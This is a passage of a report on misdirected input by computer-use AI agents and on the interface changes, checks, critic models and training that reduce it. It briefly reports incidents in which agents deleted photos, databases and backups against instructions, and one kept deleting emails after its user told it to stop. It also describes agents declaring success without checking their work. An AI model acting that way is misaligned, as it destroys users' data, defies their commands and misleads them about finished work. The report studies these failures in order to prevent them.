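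Under other rules, users should be able to predict the system's next actions and take full control, and they should have enough time to intervene. A display should also help them notice when the system is wrong about its surroundings, even if the system cannot detect the error. A desktop could do this by showing the agent's intended window next to the one that has focus.

Jalaeian and colleagues based their rules on a review of 120 articles and revised them after two rounds of feedback from designers and human factors specialists. They say the rules still need testing in practice.

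Reports of real incidents show what can happen when people cannot follow or stop an agent. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorts 695 incidents from two public databases into 12 types of failure. The table shows four of these types. An incident can belong to more than one type. "High autonomy" means the agent took the lead while the person delegated, approved or observed.

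| Failure | Incidents | High autonomy | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user cannot see what the agent is doing | 38 | 19 | Claude Cowork deleted a folder with about 15 years of family photographs while tidying a desktop |
| The user cannot easily pause, redirect or limit the agent | 81 | 36 | Replit's agent deleted a company's database despite instructions not to change anything |
| There is no time to step in | 60 | 54 | A Cursor agent deleted a database and its backups in about nine seconds |
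| An attempt to stop the agent or take over fails | 42 | 17 | An OpenClaw agent kept deleting emails after its user told it to stop |

The OpenClaw user knew what the agent was doing but could not stop it from her phone. By the time she reached her computer and ended the program, the agent had deleted more than 200 emails.

Wang and colleagues warn that their counts cover publicly reported incidents and do not measure how often each failure occurs. The collection also includes chatbots and voice assistants, and none of the four types is specific to misdirected input. The collection supports the case for better supervision more than it supports any claim about agents' mode errors.

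Constant supervision also burdens users. Zhang, Chen and colleagues analysed 221 Reddit posts and interviewed 14 users for *Characterizing Unintended Consequences in Human-GUI Agent Collaboration for Web Browsing* (2025). Some users watched the agent and stepped in when necessary, or ran it on an isolated system. These precautions often took considerable effort, and too many requests for confirmation disrupted users' work.

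Supervising an agent is harder for people who cannot see the screen. In the study with blind users, the agent gave audio feedback after each action, which, like Monk's keystroke sounds, was too late to prevent that action. One participant wanted the agent to ask before clicking anything important, and another sometimes just wanted to know "where I am" and what to do next.

### Does the comparison add anything?

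The best argument for treating these failures as mode errors is that doing so directs attention to the interface's design as well as the model. Liu and colleagues gave agents similar tasks on interfaces that differed in design. The changes included clearer signs of the current state and more consistent layouts, and success rates rose by up to 46 percentage points. People could still use the revised interfaces without apparent difficulty. But the researchers chose tasks that depended on the parts they had changed, and not all the changes concerned modes, so the result does not measure the benefit of showing modes more clearly.

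The case against the comparison is that ordinary technical terms often lead more directly to a repair. The screenshot tool that closed a drop-down list had a software defect, which a developer could fix without considering what the agent believed. A model that clicks a memorised position has a problem with perception. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) offers another alternative from cybernetics, the study of control and feedback. It attributes some failures to agents repeating sequences from their training without a model of how the interface changes.

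Chen and Wang explain timing failures without referring to human error. They record when the screen changes, when the agent receives an observation, when it commits to an action and can no longer change its decision, and when the program receives the action. In two of their runs, the agent's click came 400 milliseconds after the observation, and a notification disappeared before the click arrived. In one, the notification disappeared after the agent had committed to the click, so faster delivery might have helped. In the other, it disappeared before the agent committed, but the agent's latest screenshot still showed it, so the agent needed a newer one. Calling both clicks mode errors would hide this difference.

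However, separate technical labels can hide what failures have in common. A transparent window, an unexpected input method and a late dialog have different causes, but in each case it helps to ask what will receive the next input and what that input will do. The concept of a mode error is useful for asking these questions, even when the explanation for a person's mistake does not apply to the agent. The research on human mode errors applies much more directly to the person supervising the agent.

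## Which changes to interfaces and input channels would help?

An agent makes a mode error when f(x, u) ≠ f(x′, u) and the difference matters. Developers can prevent this in two ways. They can give the agent better information, so that the state it believes in, x′, is closer to the actual state x. Or they can give it inputs whose effect depends on less of the state. Suppose the state consists of the keyboard focus, k, and everything else, r. If an input u satisfies

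f((k, r), u) = f((k′, r), u)

for every k and k′, the agent can be completely wrong about the focus and still get the effect it wants. Keystrokes do not satisfy this condition, but some other ways of entering text do.

### Reporting the hidden state

The smallest change is to have the tool layer add a few facts to each observation. The table lists four that are relevant to cases described earlier.

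| Fact to report | Case it bears on | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The focused element and its window | The Coursera agent that typed before selecting the search bar | The focus moves before the keystrokes arrive |
| The position and stacking order of windows, including transparent ones | The status window that covered WhatsApp's send button | The agent does not compare the list with the point it clicks |
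| Open modal dialogs and the elements they block | Lists that mix a dialog's buttons with those behind it | A program draws its own dialog, which the operating system does not recognise as one |
| The input method, keyboard layout and Caps Lock | The pinyin input method that captured Python code | The agent does not know what the input method will do to its text |

Developers using Anthropic's desktop tool can return more than "OK" after a click, so the result could include the current keyboard focus. Anthropic suggests adding metadata such as "display state" to screenshots, but it does not define a field for keyboard focus.

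In the form example, after the agent clicks the name field, the tool layer could return "Clicked. Keyboard focus: text field 'Name' in window 'New contact'. Input method: US English." If the click had missed, the message would show focus on another element or on none, and the agent could click again before typing.

This works only if the agent reads the reply before it types, which Claude can't do if it requests the click and the typing together. Anthropic tells developers to stop such a batch at the first action that fails, but a click on the wrong element doesn't count as a failure unless the tool layer checks for it. Developers can also limit Claude to one action per turn, which lets it read each reply before acting again but takes more turns.

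An accessibility tree, the list of interface elements that a program reports, can be wrong. Many desktop programs, including Slack and Visual Studio Code, use Electron, a framework based on a web browser's engine. Bonacci (2026) found in *Inside macOS window internals* that these programs stop updating their accessibility trees when another window covers them. An undocumented macOS function keeps the trees current. Without it, an agent could receive an old list of elements with a new screenshot.

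The best evidence on whether agents would use such reports comes from the switch experiment, in which telling the models the switch's position helped some but made little difference to others. The experiment did not test reports of focus.

### Naming the window or element

Addressed input goes to a named window or element instead of whatever has focus or lies under the pointer. Cua Driver, an open-source tool layer for macOS, Windows and Linux, works this way. Its developer, Cua, describes the following procedure:

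1. The agent lists the open windows and chooses one. A process number and a window number identify it.
2. The agent asks for the state of that window. The driver returns its accessibility tree and a screenshot in one reply, and the tree gives each element a token.
3. The agent sends an action with the token of the element it wants. The driver uses the operating system's accessibility functions to operate the element directly, for example by triggering a button's own "press" action. The window can stay in the background, and the user's pointer does not move.
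4. If the tree does not contain the element, or the action has no effect, the agent sends a click at a point in the window's screenshot. The driver delivers the click to that window without bringing it to the front. When the agent wants to type, this click first puts the focus in the right field.
5. In a browser, the agent can instead use tools that act on the elements of the page.
6. As a last resort, the agent asks the driver to bring the window to the front, deliver the input and then restore the previous application. Bonacci, DuPont and Wendt (2026), in *Computer-Use 2.0*, put the interruption at a few milliseconds.

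The driver rejects an ambiguous or malformed address before sending anything. It also rejects a token from an outdated tree, so the agent has to read the window again. After each action, the driver labels the result as confirmed, unverifiable, partial, refused or probably without effect. Only an action on an element, as in step 3, can count as confirmed, because the driver can read the new state back through the accessibility functions.

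Step 3 would probably have worked in the WhatsApp case, because the driver would have pressed the send button directly, despite the transparent window on top of it.

Delivering a click to a background window is difficult. On macOS, the usual function for simulated clicks puts them into the same stream as clicks from the physical mouse, so the pointer jumps to the target. Bonacci tried a function that sends the click to a single process, but Chrome ignored the click. He eventually used SkyLight, a part of macOS, and sent a decoy click to a point outside every window so that Chrome would accept the real one. Apple does not document SkyLight, so a macOS update could change it without notice.

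When the driver sends keystrokes to one process, they can't reach the user's other programs. Within the target application, though, they still go to whatever has focus. If the agent sends "Dana Reed" to a mail program while the message list has focus, the letters may act as shortcuts that archive or delete messages.

### Setting a value instead of typing

Cua Driver can also write text directly into a field. The agent sends `set_value` with the name field's identifier and the text "Dana Reed", and the driver replaces the field's contents. The driver sends no keystrokes, so the focus, Caps Lock and the input method should not affect the result. `set_value` therefore meets the condition at the start of this section for these parts of the state.

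The agent can still be wrong about the field's contents. `set_value` replaces the entire value, so to add a sentence to a draft, an agent has to read the draft and write it all back with the addition. If the user has typed something in the meantime, the agent erases it, whereas typing at the end of the draft would have kept it. This is a mode error in the broad sense, because a command that is harmless in an empty field can destroy text if the field isn't empty.

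Some programs also handle a direct write differently from typing. A search box that shows suggestions during typing may not react to a direct write. Cua warns that Electron programs and web pages can report the new value without having applied it. The driver therefore marks such writes as unverifiable and recommends another method.

### Where addressed input fails

According to Cua's *FAQ*, an agent on macOS can still read a minimised window's elements and press its buttons, but Return, Space and Tab only produce a warning beep. Cua recommends using `set_value`, or pressing a button such as "Submit" instead of the Return key. The keystrokes are lost rather than sent to the wrong place, so the main danger is that the agent assumes they worked.

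Shortcuts that take the focus are more dangerous. Command+L moves the cursor to Chrome's address bar and brings Chrome to the front, even if the driver sent the shortcut to Chrome in the background. If the user is writing an email at that moment, the next few words may go into the address bar, although the agent used addressed input correctly. Cua advises agents to open a web address by passing it to Chrome directly.

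Chrome's engine can convert a right-click on the content of a web page into a left-click, so an agent trying to open an image's menu might follow a link instead. The problem does not affect elements that the agent can address through the accessibility tree.

Some programs, including the 3D program Blender and many games, draw their whole interface as a picture. They list almost no elements for the agent to refer to by name. Blender also ignores events sent only to its process, so the driver has to bring it to the front and move the real pointer. While this happens, the user and the agent again compete for the same mouse and keyboard.

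Cua offers an optional extension that finds text, icons and controls in a screenshot of such a program. The agent can use each screenshot for only one action, so it has to look again after every action. The driver also rejects screenshots older than 60 seconds, but this limit would rarely prevent an outdated click, since most of the measured gaps between observation and action were under 15 seconds. The extension also lengthens the gap, because analysing a screenshot takes 2 to 2.5 seconds on macOS and 8 to 9 seconds on Windows.

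On Linux systems that use Wayland, the newer of two common display systems, a program generally cannot send keystrokes to another program's window. Cua Driver does not send them in the background on these systems, because they could go to the wrong application. The agent can instead try an accessibility action or bring the window to the front.

All of this comes from Cua's own descriptions. The company tests whether its driver delivers input correctly, but those tests do not show whether agents that use it make fewer mistakes. It has not published a comparison of the same agent with and without addressed input.

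### Working in the background

OpenAI brought a similar idea to a mainstream product shortly before Cua did. *Codex for (almost) everything* (2026), dated April 16, announced background computer use for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex clicks and types with its own cursor, and several agents can work on one Mac "without interfering with your own work in other apps". OpenAI does not explain how it delivers the input. In MacStories' *OpenAI’s New Codex App Has the Best ‘Computer Use’ Feature*, a reviewer who tried it also describes Codex operating several applications without bringing them to the front.

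Cua released its driver six days after OpenAI's announcement. Anthropic followed in September (Gangwar, 2026, *Here's how both Claude and you can use the same computer simultaneously*), and Google's Gemini gained the ability in November (Pandey, 2026, *Google Gemini can now control your Mac while you keep working*).

Background work mainly protects the user. If the user clicks in another window while Codex is filling in a form, "Dana Reed" should still go to the form, and the user's own typing should stay where it belongs. However, OpenAI promises this only for "other apps", and its user instructions, *Computer Use*, recommend having Codex use a different browser from the one the user is working in. *Computer Use* also tells users to cancel the task if Codex starts interacting with the wrong window, so OpenAI evidently expects that an agent with its own cursor will still sometimes choose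 the wrong one.

The separation is also incomplete. Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork* explains that on macOS 15 or later, Claude works in background windows and "generally waits" if the user is typing. Claude asks for permission only the first time in each session that a task needs the full screen. On Windows, Codex launched without background operation. It moves the real pointer on the active desktop, according to an OpenAI notice quoted in The Tech Outlook's *OpenAI rolls out Windows support for Codex’s Computer Use* in May 2026.

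### Limiting the damage

Developers can also assume that some input will go to the wrong place and limit the places it can reach. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, does this when it controls the screen. The table draws on Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer from the CLI* and its desktop app guide, though the last column is partly inference.

| Restriction | What it prevents | What it leaves open |
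|---|---|---|
| The user approves each application | Deliberate use of other applications | Every mistake inside an approved application |
| Claude Code hides other visible applications while Claude works | Clicks and text landing in an unrelated window | A hidden or new application opening during the task |
| Only one Claude session can control the computer at a time | One session moving the focus while another is typing | Input from the user or another company's agent |
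| Claude can click but not type in terminals and code editors | Stray text running as a command or changing code | Clicks on buttons such as "Run" |
| Claude can see browsers and trading platforms but not operate them | Direct clicks and typing in them | A link in another application opening a web page |

These restrictions would help if the click on the name field missed. Hiding the user's email and chat programs would keep "Dana Reed" out of a message to a colleague. If a terminal had the focus, Claude Code should refuse to type. But if another field of the same form still had the focus, none of the restrictions would stop the name from going there.

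To enforce the rule about terminals, the software has to work out which application would receive the text. It could also pass that information to the model, combining the restriction with the first remedy.

The lock on sessions lasts from Claude's first use of the screen until the session ends, even if the task finishes earlier. Cua instead lets several agents work at once in separate windows. They all share one keyboard and one focus, so the driver accepts ordinary input one action at a time. That does not protect a click followed by typing, because another agent can click in between. Bonacci and colleagues therefore recommend giving each agent its own set of windows.

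Claude Code leaves the user's terminal on the screen so that the user can follow Claude's work, but hides it from the screenshots. A possible side effect is that Claude may see a button that the terminal covers, much as in the WhatsApp case. Claude Code allows input only to approved applications, so it may block a click there or pass it through to the button, but Anthropic does not describe what happens.

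A user can stop Claude from anywhere by pressing Escape, and Claude Code keeps the key press from reaching other programs, so it won't also close a dialog. Anthropic does not explain what happens if Claude itself presses Escape. The program desktop-agent ended its own run by doing so.

Vendors give security as the main reason for these restrictions. OpenAI bars Codex from operating terminals because Codex could use them to get around its security policies. Anthropic limits Claude's use of browsers and terminals partly to steer it towards more suitable tools. Neither company reports how often its restrictions have stopped a misplaced click or keystroke. Anthropic warns that Claude can still affect a blocked application through one that the user has allowed.

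When OpenAI's Codex works on a locked Mac, it temporarily unlocks the computer, covers every display and blocks local use. If it detects local keyboard or pointer input, it locks the Mac again. This should keep the user's input separate from the agent's, but it means only one of them can use the computer at a time.

### Bypassing the screen

An agent that does not use the screen cannot click the wrong window. Anthropic has Claude try the most precise tool first. Claude uses a direct connection to a service such as Gmail if there is one, a command if one can do the task, and a browser tool for web pages. It controls the screen only when nothing else will work.

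In *GUI vs. CLI*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared agents that use the screen with agents that use commands. They prepared 440 tasks in 18 desktop applications, such as adding labels to a recording in the audio editor Audacity, and gave both kinds of agent the same goal, starting state and final check for each task. The screen agents could only look at the screen, click and type. The command agents had to use a set of commands supplied for each application, which the researchers call skills, and could not edit files directly.

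| Model | Tasks completed on screen | Tasks completed with commands |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 24.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.9% | 24.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.1% | 25.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | Not tested | 48.2% |

All three models tested with both commands and the screen did at least 20 percentage points better on the screen. The main reason seems to be that the commands were incomplete. They could satisfy only 37.6% of the conditions in the final checks. After an AI agent added the missing functions, GPT-5.5's success rate rose from 48.2% to 69.3%. The repairs were based on the same checks that decided whether a task had succeeded, so Zhou and colleagues treat 69.3% as an upper bound and do not expect the repaired commands to work as well on new tasks.

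The researchers also read 80 failed command-line attempts and 80 failed screen attempts, and gave each a main cause. On the command line, 75 of the 80 failures (93.8%) came from commands that were missing or did not work as documented. On the screen, 61.3% were failures to carry out a procedure, such as skipping a confirmation or doing steps in the wrong order. In the other 38.7%, the agent could not find the right menu or control. Neither screen category counts misdirected input separately, so the study does not show how many mode errors the commands avoided.

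It does show that the kinds of errors change. In one task, an agent had to set Audacity's default sample format to 32-bit float. The supplied commands did not cover this setting, so the agent changed another one with a plausible name and left the real setting unchanged. No window or focus was involved, but the agent was still wrong about what its action would do. In another task, an agent had to add a sphere to a drawing in the design program FreeCAD and label it "Planet". In the graphical interface, FreeCAD would have automatically given the object the internal name "Sphere". The agent's object failed the check because its internal name was also "Planet".

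Commands were better for work with many repetitive steps. When asked to draw a four-page diagram, command-line agents created the pages, shapes and connections directly, while agents using the screen ran out of steps. With the repaired commands, GPT-5.5 averaged 163 seconds per task, compared with 456 for GPT-5.4 using the screen. But it still scored lower on spreadsheets (41.7% against 61.1%) and web tasks (35.3% against 88.2%).

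Better instructions barely improved the success rate of agents working through the screen. For 176 of the tasks, the researchers spelled out the menus, dialogs and order of steps. GPT-5.4's success rate rose from 59.7% to 60.2%, a difference of one task, although its average time fell by a fifth. Not knowing the procedure was apparently a small part of the problem. The agent still had to find the controls and keep track of what it had already done.

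In the form example, a contacts program might offer a command that creates a contact and takes the name "Dana Reed" as a parameter. The name then goes into the correct field regardless of what is on the screen. But commands can also depend on hidden state. If the program has a personal and a work address book and the command uses whichever was opened last, the contact can still end up in the wrong one. Making the address book a required parameter would remove that dependence.

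Few agents outside an experiment have to choose one method for a whole task. Bonacci and colleagues give the example of an agent that changes a setting and sees nothing happen. With only a screenshot, it can look for a visible clue and click again. If it can also read files, it can check the program's log or saved settings to find out whether the program rejected the change.

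## Which checks can the agent make before and after it acts?

Just before an action, the agent can run a precondition check, which tests whether the interface is in the state the action assumes. This can keep input out of the wrong place. After the action, the agent can run a postcondition check, which tests whether the action had the intended effect. This comes too late to prevent a mistake, but it can reveal one before the agent builds on it. If the action sends an email or places an order, only a precondition check can prevent the harm.

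*StateMirror* (2026) defines the first kind of check precisely for agents that write code, and the definition works equally well for clicks and keystrokes. Let φ(a) be the set of things that an action a assumes, and let s be the actual state. The false assumptions are

H(a, s) = {p ∈ φ(a) : p is false in s}

The precondition check passes if this set is empty. For a paste into a Word document, φ(a) might contain three assumptions: the right document is in the active window, the text cursor is in its body, and the clipboard holds the right data.

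### Checking a paste

A checked action could work like this:

```
checked_action(action, assumptions, expected):
    repeat up to 3 times:
        state = read_state()
        if any assumption is false in state:
            repair the state
            start the next attempt
        send(action)
        result = read_result()
        if result is unclear:
            wait, then read the result again   # do not resend
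        if result matches expected:
            continue with the task
        find out what the action changed
        if that change is reversible:
            undo it
            start the next attempt
        else:
            stop and tell the user
    stop and tell the user
```

One of the agents described earlier copied data from Excel, failed to switch to Word and pasted the data back into the spreadsheet. With these checks, the same task would run as follows:

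1. The software asks the operating system for the active window. The answer is Excel, so the agent does not paste.
2. The agent brings Word to the front. The software reads the state again, and now all three assumptions hold.
3. The agent pastes.
4. The software reads the text around the cursor in Word and compares it with the clipboard. It also checks that the spreadsheet has not changed.

A dialog could still take the focus between the second and third steps. In the fourth step, the agent would then find that the data is missing from Word. Pasting again immediately would be a mistake, because the data may have gone somewhere else. The agent first has to find out where it went and undo the paste there.

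The limit of three attempts also matters because agents can repeat an action without making progress. Shao and colleagues found this pattern of defect in 26 of their 40 applications, which made it the most common.

A check covers only the assumptions that someone thought to include. In the pinyin case, a check of the active window and text field might have passed, so the agent also needed to read back the text it had typed.

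### When several actions run together

Checks are harder to fit in when the model requests several actions at once, such as a click, some typing and a screenshot. If one action fails, Anthropic tells developers to skip the rest and return an error for each, with the text "Not executed: an earlier computer action in this turn failed."

A click on the wrong element passes this rule, as noted earlier. Suppose the agent wants to search for "pictures of cats", but its click lands on a list of email messages next to the search field:

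| Action | What happens | Result the model receives |
|---|---|---|
| `left_click` | The message list takes the focus | "OK" |
| `type` | The letters act as shortcuts, and some messages move to the archive | "OK" |
| `screenshot` | The tool layer captures the changed list | An image |

The operating system carried out every action the tool layer sent, so none counts as a failure. The model can't detect the mistake until the typing is finished. If the batch had included a Return key press before the screenshot, that would have gone to the wrong place too.

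A developer could make the existing rule much more useful by adding a focus check after the click. If the search field did not have the focus, the tool layer would report the click as an error, and the typing would not run. But `left_click` takes only a position and any modifier keys, so the call doesn't identify which element the agent meant to click. The tool layer could instead require that typing follow a click on an editable field. This would keep the text out of the message list, but not out of the wrong text field. To catch that error too, the developer would need a custom tool that requires the model to name its target.

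The agent could instead send one action at a time, but in the timings described earlier, this slowed GPT-6 Astra down without improving its score. *Hybrid Computer Use* instructs the model to group the actions it can already decide on, and to split the group when the next action needs a new observation. It also instructs the model to check what it has selected before applying a command to the selection. By that standard, the agent should group the click and the typing only if it can be confident that the click will select the field.

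If developers have a person confirm important actions, Anthropic tells them to ask for confirmation before each action in a batch, because one batch can complete a whole multistep operation.

### Judging whether an action worked

A new screenshot helps only if the model looks for evidence of failure. Claude tends to assume success, so Anthropic recommends prompting it to take a screenshot after each step, state in one sentence what the image shows, and say whether the step succeeded. Claude should move on only after confirming that the step worked, and otherwise "try again". That last instruction is risky on its own when input has gone to the wrong place, because a second attempt may repeat the damage.

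The screen can also look right when the work is incomplete. Zhou and colleagues found that agents using the screen sometimes took a plausible series of steps and immediately declared success, without checking that the exported file existed or that the program had saved the change.

Several systems give the model stricter rules for what counts as evidence. *EchoPath* (2026) prompts the model to compare screenshots from before and after an action. The model may report success only if the second screenshot directly shows the expected outcome or other evidence proves it. It must not infer success from "assumed keyboard focus" or from a program running. When the text must be exact, the model has to check for extra or missing characters as well as the requested words.

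*OS-Themis* (2026), which uses models to judge agents' work, tells its verifier to treat the agent's reasoning as a sign of what the agent intended, never as proof of what happened. The verifier must answer "uncertain" if important evidence is missing.

That third answer is useful because it calls for a different response. *Coati* (2026), a system for Android phones, sorts outcomes into success, failure and unknown. After an unknown outcome, the agent observes the screen again without assuming that the action worked. A slow program would often produce an unknown outcome, and an agent that treated the delay as a failure might type the same text twice.

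The agent also has to act on the result of a check. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* uses the term "feedback blindness" for a model's tendency to repeat its earlier plan without taking the latest result into account. The paper recommends that an agent write down the expected and observed results of each action and go to a diagnosis step if they differ. It also recommends that, before an action that depends on the state of the screen, the agent name the element it needs and verify that it is there. The paper does not test these recommendations.

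### Building checks into the tool layer

Developers can also leave part of the checking to ordinary software. *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* (2026), by Huawei's openJiuwen team, describes a tool layer in which every click or keystroke must specify its window. The software sends the input only if it can bring that window to the front. It then reports whether the action succeeded and, if it did, returns a new image of the window. If the model keeps making a call that fails in the same way, the software first warns it and then blocks the call.

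In the Excel case, the agent would have had to name Word as the target of its paste. If Word had not come to the front, the data would have stayed on the clipboard. But the check covers only the window, so it would not detect that the wrong field in the right window had the focus.

The agent can also read a saved file back from disk, which addresses the problem Zhou and colleagues observed. The software separately counts the edits in each window since the agent last used the save shortcut, and reports unsaved work to the model.

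The system completed 93.5% of tasks on OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of OSWorld, which is 10.1 percentage points more than Anthropic's own agent achieved with the same model. Its main loop makes no extra calls to the model. The checks account for only part of the improvement, because the system also manages the model's context differently and examines the computer before each task begins. The team reports that removing any of the system's three main mechanisms lowered accuracy or raised cost.

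Shao and colleagues built MalvaGuard, a program that scans an agent's source code for missing checks before anyone runs the agent. It searches for places where the agent calls a model, observes the screen or acts, then looks for a suitable check, usually in the same function. If it finds none, it reports a defect.

The researchers tested MalvaGuard on 20 applications that they had not used to develop its rules. They had confirmed 112 real defects in these applications. MalvaGuard reported 150 defects, of which 86 were real. Its precision was 57.3% (86/150), and its recall was 76.8% (86/112).

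In one correct report, MalvaGuard found that the web agent Skyvern recorded an action as completed immediately after performing it, without checking the page again. MalvaGuard also raised a false alarm about Skyvern code that pressed Escape to clear a possible overlay and waited 0.3 seconds before trying again. It reported a missing check, but the code handed control back to the model if the attempt failed.

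MalvaGuard found all the badly formatted commands but was weaker on missing preconditions. The code that types text may be in one file and the code that activates the window in another, and a program that examines one function at a time can't determine whether the activation always runs before the typing. MalvaGuard had similar difficulty with wrong screen positions and missing progress checks. It is therefore least reliable for some of the defects most likely to misdirect input. Even when it finds a check, it does not show that the check works.

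### A critic that looks before the click

A second model can examine an action before the tool layer carries it out. Lee, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *A History-Aware Visually Grounded Critic for Computer Use Agents*, trained a critic with 8 billion parameters for this purpose. At each step, it does two jobs:

- Before the agent plans, the critic compares the last two screenshots and updates a short record of what the agent has achieved so far.
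- After the agent proposes an action, the software draws a red X on the screenshot at the exact point of the click. The critic identifies the element under the X, predicts what the click will do and compares this with the task.

If the critic rates the action "bad", it explains the error and the agent gets one chance to revise the action. The researchers trained the critic on 52,000 examples, including 12 kinds of artificial mistakes. One kind is typing without first selecting the search field, as the Coursera agent did.

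The researchers tested the critic on web, phone and Windows tasks. The average success rate rose from 41.4% to 50.4% with Gemini 3 Flash as the agent, and from 31.0% to 38.3% with Qwen3-VL-32B. The table shows Qwen3-VL-32B's results on the web tasks, where they tested the critic's two jobs separately.

| Check | Tasks completed | Time per step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.0% | 8.2 s |
| Trained critic, examining the proposed action only | 21.4% | 15.2 s |
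| Trained critic, keeping the record only | 23.4% | 11.5 s |
| Trained critic, both jobs | 25.3% | 17.4 s |
| Qwen3-VL-32B itself as an untrained critic | 16.9% | 37.9 s |

Keeping an accurate record helped slightly more than examining the click, and took less time. An agent that knows its last attempt failed is less likely to continue as if it had succeeded. The researchers do not report how many misdirected clicks or keystrokes the critic prevented.

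The critic also makes one cause of mode errors more likely. It examines the same screenshot as the agent, and the screen can change in the meantime. A step takes about twice as long with the critic, so the screen has about twice as long to change. A quick comparison of the screen or the window list just before the click, as described earlier, would complement the critic.

### Training agents to notice and recover

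Agents can also learn to check their own work, but ordinary training may make them worse at it, because most of the examples show people completing tasks without mistakes. In 2025, *GUI-Reflection* tested a general model with 8 billion parameters by giving it two screenshots and asking whether an action had achieved a stated purpose. The model recognised 51.1% of the failures before ordinary training on graphical interfaces and 21.6% afterwards.

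The researchers then added three kinds of exercise: judging whether an action had worked, choosing how to undo it, and trying again with knowledge of the earlier mistake. The model now recognised 93.5% of the failures, but it also judged 18.4% of the successful actions to be failures, up from 5.6% after ordinary training. If that rate held in real work and the model checked every step, it would raise about nine false alarms in a task of 50 successful steps.

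In a separate test on harder phone tasks, adding examples of recovery to the agent's training raised its success rate from 14.6% to 23.6%. Letting it practise on a live phone system, with automatic corrections of its mistakes, raised the rate to 34.7%.

Many of these examples contained artificial mistakes, which may differ from the ones agents actually make. *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (Bu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared failed runs by 12 agents with three existing training sets. The training sets mostly contained simple, immediately obvious errors, such as a click with no effect. The agents' own errors more often involved planning or progress, and some showed only several steps later.

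Bu and colleagues generated training examples from agents' failures. Their software finds the step where a run went wrong, restores the computer to that point and has the agent try again with advice drawn from other attempts at the task. It also returns to uncertain points in successful runs to find new ways the agent can fail.

They tested whether the source of the mistakes matters by training the same model on 100,000 examples, 10,000 of which showed recovery from a mistake. The model completed 16.1% of OSWorld tasks when the mistakes were made by people and 18.8% when they were made by agents. The share of tasks it completed in all four runs rose from 8.4% to 11.6%.

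Performance peaked when recovery examples made up 10% of the training set. At 30%, the model did worse than with none. Some of the agents the researchers trained also wasted steps by reflecting too much.

Detecting a mistake early helps even a well-trained agent. Bu and colleagues' larger model completed 41.8% of the tasks when it took over one step after a mistake, and 33.2% when it took over five steps after.

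*Don't Act Blindly* (2026) trained agents to state the expected result of each action and verify it at the next step, and found that they recovered better from failures. But its recovery tests assumed that a failed action leaves the screen unchanged. Misdirected input may change the screen, so it may be harder to notice than these results suggest.

### Showing the agent earlier examples

An agent may judge the current state better if it compares the screen with examples from earlier tasks. Choi and colleagues tested this with GPT-5.4-mini on OSWorld. They first gave the agent full screenshots from similar tasks, then images cropped to the area that each action had affected. Their complete system, AGMem, also limited the examples to the agent's current subtask and kept a separate collection of examples showing how to recover from errors.

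| Examples given to the agent | Tasks completed | Misread state | Grounding errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.3% | 73.1% | 27.5% |
| Full screenshots | 20.4% | 69.6% | 36.1% |
| Cropped images | 25.8% | 68.3% | 32.1% |
| AGMem | 27.2% | 32.3% | 22.5% |

Full screenshots slightly reduced misreadings of the screen but led to more clicks that missed their targets. Choi and colleagues think irrelevant details distracted the model. Cropping the images removed about half of the extra missed clicks. Only the complete system made fewer errors of both kinds than the model made without examples.

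AGMem cut the share of tasks with a misread screen by more than half, but the success rate rose only from 25.8% with cropped images to 27.2%. Many of the misreadings may therefore have been harmless, or the agent may also have failed those tasks for other reasons.

The recovery examples helped in the VLC task mentioned earlier, where the agent missed the Play button and assumed it had finished. AGMem's error detector flagged the mistake. The agent then reopened the dialog with Ctrl+N and completed the task.

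### Can a check repeat the mistake?

The main objection to these checks is that a model that has misread a screenshot may misread it again. A check's value therefore depends on how often it misses the errors the agent has made. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent is wrong about the active window in 2% of its actions. A check that misses 10% of these errors reduces the error rate to 0.2%, but one that repeats the agent's mistake 80% of the time reduces it only to 1.6%.

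Lee and colleagues' results support the objection. When Qwen3-VL-32B acted as its own critic, its average success rate across the three kinds of task rose by only 1.5 percentage points. Their smaller, specially trained critic raised it by 7.3 points, although part of that gain came from the record of earlier steps.

They also found that a critic can rely too much on the agent's description of its own action. A description such as "clicking the search field" reflects the agent's understanding of the screen, which may be wrong. During training, they hid the description in 30% of the examples so that the critic had to look at the screen. The success rate on phone tasks was 51.5% with this measure and 47.1% without it.

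Even a perfect critic model cannot find information that the screenshot doesn't contain. In the WhatsApp case, a transparent window covered the send button, but the screenshot didn't show it. A critic model would have seen the red X on the button and approved the click.

The table compares the evidence that different checks use.

| Check | New evidence | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| The same model looks at the same screenshot again | None | Its own misreading, hidden state and later changes |
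| A separately trained critic looks at the same screenshot | None, but a second reading | Hidden state and later changes |
| A model looks at a new screenshot after the action | The visible result | Effects outside the image, or ones the model misreads |
| Software asks which element has the focus, or which window is under the pointer | The system's own record | A change just after the check, or an inaccurate report |
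| Software reads the text field or saved file after the action | The actual result | Side effects elsewhere |

The last two checks are the most independent, because they do not rely on a model's reading of an image. They suit text well, since software can compare the field's contents with the intended text character by character. They work less well for programs such as Blender that report few elements.

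NightWatch, Su and colleagues' screen-watching system, can also check afterwards whether an action had an unexpected outcome. They found that small models read the state of a screen reliably but make poor decisions, so NightWatch uses a small model only to read the screen, and ordinary code compares the model's answers with fixed thresholds to decide whether to intervene.

A check that uses independent evidence of the interface's state can still miss one kind of error, because the agent usually supplies the expected state for comparison. If the agent has confused two open Word documents and names the wrong one as its target, the active window will match that target, the paste will succeed and the text will appear where expected. To catch this error, a check has to compare the agent's target with the user's request.

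## How can one test whether a change reduces misdirected input?

If a developer adds a focus check to an agent and compares how many of the same tasks it completes before and after, the comparison can miss misdirected input. The agent may correct its mistake and still pass, or leave damage that the final check of the task doesn't cover.

*D-GARA* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for Android agents, scores only the final state of the screen so that agents can take detours and make temporary mistakes without penalty. This is a fair way to judge whether an agent completes its task, but it doesn't measure how often input went to the wrong place.

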